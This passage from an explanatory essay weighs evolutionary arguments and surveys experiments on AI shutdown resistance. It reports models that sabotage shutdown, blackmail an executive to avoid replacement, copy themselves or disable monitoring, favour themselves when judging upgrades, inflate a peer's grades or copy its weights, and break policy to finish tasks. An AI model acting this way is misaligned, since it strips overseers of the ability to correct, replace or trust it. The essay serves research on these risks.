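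The figures also depend on how one defines information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises the geneticist Motoo Kimura's method, in which the spread of a type from a share *p* of the population to all of it creates log₂(1/*p*) bits. By that measure, the spread creates ten bits if the type starts with one individual in 1,024, but only one bit if the same type starts with half the population. "About one bit per generation" is therefore a rough estimate of how slowly selection creates information.

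### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent computes a direction for every parameter at each step. Suppose 1,000 parameters all start at 5 and each has the earlier error, (w − 3)², so the total error is 4,000. One step of a tenth of the slope moves every parameter to 4.6 and lowers the total to 2,560. A mutation that moves one parameter by 0.4 goes the wrong way half the time and lowers the total by only 1.44 when it goes the right way. A search that tried one such mutation after another would need about 2,000 trials to match one step of gradient descent.

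Calculating all 1,000 slopes usually takes only about three times as much computation as calculating the error. Real evolution does better than this one-at-a-time search because a population can test many mutations at once and recombination can bring the good ones together. It also works when there is no smooth error to follow.

The data used to compute a gradient limits how much useful information it contains, so a gradient with a trillion numbers doesn't contain a trillion useful bits. In next-word prediction, a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.2 carries about 2.3 bits, so ten trillion such words would carry about 2 × 10^13 bits. Our ancestors have had perhaps 600 million generations since the first nervous systems, if each averaged a year. At one bit per generation, that comes to 6 × 10^8 bits. The text would therefore supply tens of thousands of times as much information,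 though much of it is trivia and the model won't retain it all.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade has a limit on information more like natural selection's. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, and if the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt supplies about 0.01 bits on average.

### The computation that evolution used

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. Her central estimate was about 10^41 operations, roughly the number performed by all nervous systems since they first appeared. A million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about three trillion years for that.

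Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They assumed 10^25 neurons, mostly in insects, over a billion years, and calculated that simulating them all in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. That is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. Cotra's figure falls within this range, but the range is so wide that the estimate is only a very rough guide.

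By comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. Training runs may have grown since, but her figure would still be two trillion times larger than a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

AI systems may not be very far from agency despite this gap, because language models learn from text by people whose brains had already evolved. A student with a textbook can learn calculus in a year, although mathematicians took many centuries to develop it. Text similarly gives models worked examples of planning, persuasion and self-defence, so they don't have to rediscover these skills. Some models trained with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations can already finish software tasks that take people many hours.

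Natural selection also acted mostly on other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid much of this waste, perhaps reducing the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. However, the estimates could also be too low. If Earth was unusually lucky, a reliable rerun of evolution would have to simulate many planets.

The estimate can't be used to judge how hard self-protection is to evolve, because it counts only what neurons do. Bacteria have no neurons, so their billions of years of swimming away from harm add nothing to the total.

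### Whether AI training reruns evolution

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, distinguished two ways of applying the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In one, an automated search designs a thinking system from scratch, as evolution did. In the other, people write a learning algorithm that then learns, roughly as genes set up a brain that learns during a person's life. Byrnes expects the second because people are good at designing learning algorithms and an automated search would have to train each candidate before judging it. If training one candidate took 10^26 operations, testing 1,000 candidates in each of a million generations would take 10^35 operations.

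On this view, the time evolution took to produce brains is weak evidence about how long AI will take, and an AI would have an innate fear of death only if programmers wrote one in. Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks programmers could easily write rewards that lead to dangerous goals. A system without an innate fear of death could also learn that staying on is useful, as people learn that money is useful.

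*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, disputes a more specific comparison with human evolution. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour failed to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution's criterion. Pope argues that brains learn far faster than genes change, but that for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities leapt ahead once people could pass on knowledge through language and culture and build on it over many lifetimes. AI developers already preserve what a model learns and train it on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

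Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained people on the savannah and then released them into the modern world. A person who likes ice cream grew up with it and learned from eating it. He therefore thinks that how people acquire values during their lives is better evidence about AI training than how evolution shaped the species.

This is a good argument against assuming that gradient descent will give models an animal's survival drive. But genes still make some experiences painful, which influences what a child learns to avoid, and developers' rewards can influence what a model learns to avoid in a similar way.

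Pope acknowledges that AI abilities could still leap ahead if AI systems took over much of AI research or sought out training data that gave them new skills. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that mechanisms like these could have much the same effect as culture had on humans. Byrnes similarly argued in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) that much of the reassurance comes from models that learn by imitating people, and may not extend to systems that work out new things for themselves. Pope's argument therefore applies better to training on human text than to long periods of independent learning.

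*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. It argues that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by dinosaurs or whales, but we have found none. This is weak evidence, because few species may ever have come close to building anything, and Mills and colleagues note that the traces of an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years old might have disappeared or be hard to recognise.

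### How few generations of models there have been

Developers select among models when they choose which ones to build on, although training a single model isn't natural selection. There have been very few rounds of this selection so far. OpenAI released five numbered generations in seven years, from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-5 in 2025. Counting every intermediate version might bring a line of models to 50. If developers picked the best of 100 candidates each time, 50 rounds would supply about 330 bits of information, or roughly 40 bytes.

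In the earlier example, models that resisted replacement took 134 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority. After 50 generations, they made up only about 5%. Developers also run many smaller experiments between releases, but they choose which results to keep, as breeders do.

Blind selection has therefore had far too little time to build a complicated survival drive in AI systems step by step, as it did in animals. It needs much less time to spread a trait that training has already produced. If one candidate in 64 resists replacement, and developers choose that candidate because it scores best on other tests, the trait could spread in a single generation to every model built from it.

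## Experiments on language models facing shutdown or replacement

Researchers can test whether current models resist replacement, even if they can't say how the resistance arose. Since 2024, several groups have told language models that they were about to be shut down or replaced. Many of the models resisted at least some of the time, and researchers disagree mainly about why.

### What each cause predicts

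If a model resists shutdown or replacement only to get its task done, it should stop resisting once the task is finished or handed to a trusted successor. Neither should end the resistance of a model that has survival as a final goal. If the model resists because its instructions conflict, it should comply as soon as someone makes clear which one comes first.

| Cause of resistance | After the task is finished | After a clear order to allow shutdown | When an equally good successor takes over the task |
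|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Stops | Stops | Continues until someone clarifies them |
| Survival as an instrumental goal | Stops | Weakens if the model also cares about obeying | Stops if the model trusts the successor |
| Trained habit of getting round obstacles | Stops | Weakens | Continues |
| Playing a character | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Depends on the story |
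| Survival as a final goal | Continues | Weakens only if obeying matters more | Continues |

The role-play explanation makes the vaguest predictions, because a character can do whatever suits the story. It does suggest that models will resist shutdown or replacement more in dramatic scenes than in routine office work.

A strong enough tendency to obey will make a model comply with a clear order to allow shutdown, whatever caused its earlier resistance. Compliance therefore shows only that any tendency toward self-preservation was weaker than the tendency to obey. Resistance despite a clear order is more informative because it makes confusion an unlikely explanation.

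### Palisade's maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran the original maths test on thirteen models. They counted a model as resisting if it kept answering problems after it should have shut down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. This fell to 2% when the instruction said that it took priority over all others.

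Chin gives a very different figure for Grok 4, about 90% even under the strengthened instruction. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, because Palisade placed the instruction sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Chin also reports that in an earlier round, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without the instruction and in 7 of 100 with it. In December 2025, Palisade ran a similar test on a robot, which sometimes resisted shutdown even though its instructions allowed it.

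A strong final goal of survival should not be overridden by a one-sentence instruction, so these figures are evidence against such a goal in GPT-5 and o3. Grok 4's resistance is harder to attribute to confusion, because it persisted after the instruction explicitly addressed the conflict. It is consistent with a trained habit of getting around obstacles, or with an instrumental goal of survival in a model that gives less weight to obeying instructions than the others do.

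According to Chin, models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. This could reflect a wish to survive, but it could also have other causes. A model that will never run again can't come back and finish the problems, so an instrumental motive for resisting should also get stronger. The more dramatic wording might also encourage a model to play the role of a threatened machine.

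### Google DeepMind's clearer instructions

In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to go straight on to the next problem in 16% of runs, even when told in advance that it must comply with a shutdown. In the runs where it failed, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish its task or keep its progress. The researchers then told it that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. They also told it to keep fetching problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. With these changes, Gemini went straight on in all 1,000 runs.

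The researchers then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. It again complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, with or without the threat of replacement. Given the number of runs, the true rate of resistance under these instructions is probably below 0.3% for Gemini and below 0.6% for the OpenAI models.

Palisade had found that clearer instructions didn't remove all resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and also found it less effective than Google DeepMind's wording. The two teams' figures differ partly because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate fetch. A model that looked through its files and then complied would therefore fail only Google DeepMind's test.

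These runs are the best evidence against a strong final goal of survival, since the threat of being wiped should have revealed one. They don't distinguish confusion from an instrumental motive, because the new instruction removed both by specifying which order came first and allowing Gemini to leave the maths unfinished.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models probably do recognise that staying on is useful, but give more weight to explicit instructions. Another thought the original warning was hardly ambiguous, since someone told to take a maths quiz and to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it wouldn't normally hide the pen.

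One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. Suppose a player spots the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. The player would probably suspect a puzzle and look for a way to take the key without ending the game. This fits much of Gemini's reasoning, but such a player is also pursuing a goal, so the comparison doesn't exclude an instrumental motive. Researchers could separate confusion from an instrumental motive by leaving the instructions unclear and telling the model that another machine will submit its answers. The instructions could still confuse the model, but it would no longer have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown.

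The reader who compared the test to a quiz also suggested replacing the maths problems with a goal the model had learned in training. The researcher expected stronger resistance in that case. An instruction can override another instruction more easily than it can override a goal learned in training.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate scenario in their 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". As Chin describes it, they gave each of 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled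 the shutdown.

Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made them do so less often but didn't stop them, so confusion about the rules can't be the whole explanation.

Another version of the test removed the task as a motive. According to a passage quoted by a reader under Google DeepMind's post, the models had no explicit goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. If they were protecting themselves only to get their work done, they should have let the better system take over.

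Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Omohundro gave the same doubt as the reason to expect copies to protect themselves, and it would make the behaviour instrumental after all. Others simply made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical" or invented an ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

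Neither unclear instructions nor a trusted successor can fully explain the result, but role-play still could. The scenario has a familiar plot, with an affair, a deadline and a single email that could stop the shutdown, and a model continuing that plot would write the threat. Chin notes that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in real use and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test after changes in training.

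In December 2024, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on OpenAI's o1. By Chin's account, the lab gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would be replaced. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable the system that monitored it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1%. An instrumental motive would explain that drop, but so would role-play, because o1 could also take emphatic wording as a cue for how the scene should continue. Apollo meant the experiment to show what o1 could do and made no claim about how it would normally behave.

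### A model as judge of its own replacement

Dramatic scenarios may themselves provoke extreme behaviour, so it is useful to test models on a more routine decision. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should upgrade its AI system. Each model judged the same test scores twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. The replacement always had the higher average score, by up to five percentage points. The 1,000 scenarios covered fields such as finance and healthcare.

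A consistent judge may prefer the old system because switching is costly, or the new one because it is better, but should give the same answer whichever system it is told it is. Migliarini and colleagues measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when assigned that role, but recommended the upgrade when assigned the role of the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The table shows all four possible combinations of answers for six models.

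| Model | Keep the old system in both roles | Upgrade in both roles | Favour itself in both roles | Favour the other in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.8% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
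| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

If a model answered by tossing a coin, its results would fall in each column 25% of the time. Most of these models almost never favoured the other system, so their inconsistency isn't random. General ability doesn't explain the differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat favoured itself in 20% of scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, did so in 61%.

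An instrumental motive tied to the company's work does not explain these results well, since a better system was ready to take over. Six models also favoured themselves in 31% to 78% of the scenarios in which the prompt described the old system as a security risk that was more likely to produce malicious code.

But the result may show loyalty to an assigned side more than a wish to survive. The model favours itself in both roles, as a lawyer argues for whichever client hires her, and the proposed replacement has nothing to lose if the company turns it down. Migliarini and colleagues tried to address this by adding a neutral prompt, in which the model compares two systems unrelated to it. Qwen3-30B Instruct agreed with its own neutral verdict about 87% of the time as the replacement but only 32% of the time as the system in use. They conclude that resistance to replacement drives the inconsistency.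 However, the replacement always had the better scores, so a model that simply argued for its assigned side would also agree with the neutral verdict more often as the replacement. A better control would be to ask the model to argue for a third system that it merely sells.

Changes to the prompt also had large effects. Qwen3-30B Instruct's rate fell from 77% to 68% when the prompt described the new system as a version of the old one with further training. This fits Hao and Ho's finding that resistance depends on what a model takes itself to be. An instruction to put the company's interests above its own lowered the rate to 48%, and an instruction to accept replacement lowered it to 32%. Unclear instructions can't easily explain the remaining 32%.

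Longer reasoning made models more consistent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 70% of scenarios when it reasoned briefly and in 38% when it reasoned at length. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising that survival is useful, which would suggest an increase instead. But in this test, longer reasoning also gave a model more chance to notice its conflict of interest.

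Migliarini and colleagues then used real product names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Its low rate in the main test may therefore reflect deference rather than careful judgement. All of these answers are only recommendations, and none of the models had to act to keep its place.

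### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect another AI system. They gave eight models ordinary jobs, such as grading a second system's work or clearing files from a server. If the model did its job faithfully, the second system would be shut down or its weights would be lost. The model learned from company records or a stored memory how well the two had worked together. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the model received no instruction to protect the other system (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

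All eight models protected the other system at least some of the time. Some inflated its grades, some interfered with the shutdown and some copied its weights to another machine. They did this more often for cooperative colleagues, but also for uncooperative ones. Google's models had the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly colleague 99.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a friendly colleague's weights 97% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs will protect each other if threatened, study finds*. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the job openly and called the shutdown unethical.

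*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern. Most of its figures were rough because it used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, which gives a measured rate of 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 points. Potter's team also got different results when it reran that model with an unchanged set-up, perhaps because Google had altered the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what Gemini 3 Flash does now.

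The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Models protected the human about as often as they protected the AI, which is evidence against AI systems having a special loyalty to each other. The result fits two explanations that Potter's team had suggested, according to Fortune (2026). Models may copy the human tendency to protect others, or they may have a general aversion to harming any agent.

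A model can finish grading whether or not its colleague survives, and protecting the colleague means doing the job badly, so the coffee robot's reason for staying on doesn't apply. Models protected cooperative colleagues more, which could be because a good colleague will be useful later. But they protected uncooperative ones too, and the replication found that models biased their grades in a colleague's favour whatever the relationship had been.

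This makes it harder to confirm that models protect themselves for the sake of a task, but doesn't refute it. Models can act the same way, including by interfering with a shutdown, when doing so doesn't help the task, so these acts alone don't show an instrumental motive. A model that is averse to harming agents and counts itself as one may resist its own shutdown even with no task at stake. This could partly explain the results of Anthropic's blackmail test. Such an aversion can't be a strong motive in every setting, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all accepted being wiped when their instructions were clear.

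Potter and colleagues also found that models protected themselves more when another AI system was present. Fortune suggests that a model may infer that its shutdown would harm the other system. The second system may also just make the scenario more like a story.

Confusion explains little of this behaviour in at least one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The replication used another model to classify Kimi's reasoning and found that in 99% of the cases where Kimi misbehaved, it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. Larger Qwen3.5 models tended to protect colleagues less, though the trend was uneven. If the behaviour needed sophisticated planning, we would expect larger models to do it more.

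### How often agents take forbidden shortcuts

Most of these experiments put pressure on a model to see whether it can be made to resist. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how often agents take such steps in more ordinary work. Each of its seven tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke company policy. In one task, the agent had to finish an analysis before the company retired the virtual machine the agent was working on. It could ask for more time or tamper with the controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall with money from a different team.

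Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it in 168 runs each, so their true rates in these tasks are probably below 2%.

Comparing the eight versions shows what made the shortcut more common. The paper gives the counts in the first and last rows below, and the rest are calculated from the differences and total it reports.

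| Version of the tasks | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |

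Agents took the permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that they took it because it was useful. Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37. Both results fit either an instrumental motive or a trained habit of working around obstacles. Vague rules added ten cases, so confusion probably also contributes.

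Existential language had no visible effect, which is mild evidence against either a survival goal or role-play as the explanation. But with so few cases in either version, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 2.5 percentage points.

A review of the 86 cases supported labelling 83 of them as task-directed shortcuts. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the policy or its limits. In one blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 moved the money and said the finance department would sort it out afterwards. Given the same problem, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

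In a small follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Some of the misbehaviour therefore comes from giving an agent a job it can't complete and no acceptable way to report that.

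The 5.1% covers more than shutdown resistance, because several of the tasks concern money, accounts or stored notes. It also doesn't estimate the rate in real workplaces, because the researchers built a temptation into every task and used only short jobs in a simulated setting. The study does show that agents can do a great deal of work near such temptations without giving in, which the more dramatic experiments couldn't show. But its newest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, and stronger agents may find shortcuts they missed.

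### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers have found signs that a model may behave either better or worse than usual when it suspects a test. It may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse if it decides that it is supposed to get round the shutdown.

Google DeepMind used a second copy of Gemini, with some human checks, to read the model's reasoning after the shutdown notice. In the original version of the test, Gemini wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply. That share rose to 89% when the instructions had warned it about the shutdown. In only about 18 of 1,000 warned runs, Gemini didn't comply and voiced no such suspicion. The suspicion may not have caused the behaviour, but it was so common that these runs are weak evidence about what Gemini would do if it thought the shutdown was real.

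In Anthropic's study, however, Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. This makes it less likely that Claude was only playing along with an obvious test. The overall blackmail rate could also understate how often Claude would have attempted blackmail if it had always believed the situation was real.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear suspicion of a test in the agent's written reasoning in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and the agent took the shortcut in one of those. Agents may not write down every suspicion, so 11 is a minimum. Telling agents that someone was watching didn't reduce shortcuts. But Potter's team found models that graded their colleague honestly when they believed humans were monitoring them and protected it when they believed nobody was.

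Migliarini and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, then weakened or strengthened it while the model worked. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, weakening the pattern barely changed how often the model favoured itself, from 56.7% to 56.2%, while strengthening it lowered the rate to 39.9%. For this model, at least, recognising a test seems to hide the bias rather than create it. In Qwen3-30B Thinking, both changes lowered the rate, but the results varied so much from run to run that this may be chance.

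## How training produces or removes the behaviour

The shutdown and blackmail experiments tested finished models, so they provide little evidence about which part of training caused the behaviour. Developers usually train a language model first to predict a huge amount of human text, which is called pre-training, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. A tendency to resist shutdown could come from the pre-training text or from the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and later safety training could remove it or leave it in place.

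### Stories about AI

If models resist because they imitate the machines described in their training data, changing that data should change their behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most documents about AI, about 9% of the total, filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

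Each model then answered questions with two options, one of which went against its developers' intentions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The researchers had written the artificial documents to match only some of the questions.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
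|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that writing about AI causes some of the bad behaviour, because the rate of that behaviour fell when the researchers removed the suspected cause. The drop to 9% is weaker evidence by itself, since the model that reached 9% was trained on about 2,800 documents for each matched question, which comes close to teaching it the answers. But the rate fell just as sharply on questions without matching documents.

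The questions also cover deception, flattery and power-seeking, so the results don't show how much of a model's self-preservation comes from stories. The filter left in everything people have written about wanting to stay alive.

The effect of good examples lasted through later training. All four models went through the same further training, and the researchers then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI still made bad choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, removing every story about bad AI from the training data might not be the best policy.

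### Agents that avoided simulated death

Human writing could also teach a model to protect itself, even if the writing never mentions AI. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. The agents had no instruction to survive, but they used up energy as they moved around a grid and died when it ran out.

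In one test, the researchers told each agent to fetch treasure to the north. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed every time when the route was safe, but only 33% of the time when it led through poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per model, so the fall from 100% to 33% may represent only four runs per model.

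Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival reasoning from human text, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by varying the text. An agent that cared only about treasure could also have turned back, because it can't collect treasure if it dies on the way. The models that always entered the poison made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe route, so many of them probably died before reaching the treasure. If the poison had killed the agent only after it had collected the treasure, refusing to enter would have been much better evidence of a survival drive.

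In another test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of runs, but in only 17% when the prompt added that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as evidence that the aggression came from a real survival instinct rather than a strategy for winning a game. Role-play explains the drop at least as well, since one extra sentence was enough to change the character the model was playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the runs with either prompt, so the game wording didn't affect every model.

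### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, and says Claude models have scored zero on the same test since Claude Haiku 4.5. A longer account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three explanations for the blackmail: safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour; other training, such as coding, might have had bad side effects; or gaps in safety training might have left Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training.

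They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test Claude acted as an agent with access to email. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, much as Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account predicts.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced its misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't written about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. Running a smaller version of the safety training on another model also reduced bad behaviour slightly, whereas the rate should have risen if that training had been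 rewarding blackmail.

This is fairly good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second. The smaller run focused on safety data, so it couldn't show much about what a model learns from thousands of coding problems in which getting round an obstacle earns a reward. The success of the stories also shows only that they can change the behaviour, which they might have done whatever its cause.

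Even if Claude took the idea of blackmail from fiction, its written reasoning was often instrumental. In one example, the model's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it could not do that if it were decommissioned, so it should use the executive's affair to prevent the decommissioning. This is the same argument as the coffee robot's, but a model can learn that argument from stories too, so it is hard to classify the behaviour as either imitation or the pursuit of a goal.

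### What removed it

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI turning down temptations like those in the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the AI in the examples also discussed its values and ethics. In another set of examples, Claude faced no temptations itself and advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

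| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of turning down similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss values | 3% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the advice hardly helped, so the quality of the reasoning mattered, not just practice with dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, though that training aimed to make the model harmless.

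After the advice training, the model still recognised in its written reasoning that blackmail might save it, but rejected the idea because blackmail would be wrong and the company had the right to replace it. The training seems to have strengthened other considerations that outweigh survival, without removing the knowledge that survival is useful. This fits Thorstad's point that an agent can have several goals.

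A good score on one test can be misleading, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic has removed blackmail from one test, and probably from similar situations, but that doesn't show that its models are safe as agents.

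### Reinforcement learning

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. This early finding suggested that rewards were a cause. The models answered questionnaires and had no real shutdown to prevent, so the result concerns only what they said they wanted.

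In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. They built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks that give a model the chance to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a computer, deceive people, pretend to share their aims or hide unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model must report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace the model.

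Following one model through its training shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly than comparing finished models, which usually differ in size, data and much else. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. The reinforcement learning rewarded results that a program could check, such as correct maths answers.

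| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After examples of good answers | 25% |
| After pairs of better and worse answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

More than half of the rise from 25% to 46% happened before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning to prefer the better answer in each pair. As in Perez's finding, training on preferences seems to have increased the behaviour, but the evidence is only suggestive. During that stage, the model switched to an instrumental answer on 18 tasks and away from one on 8, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

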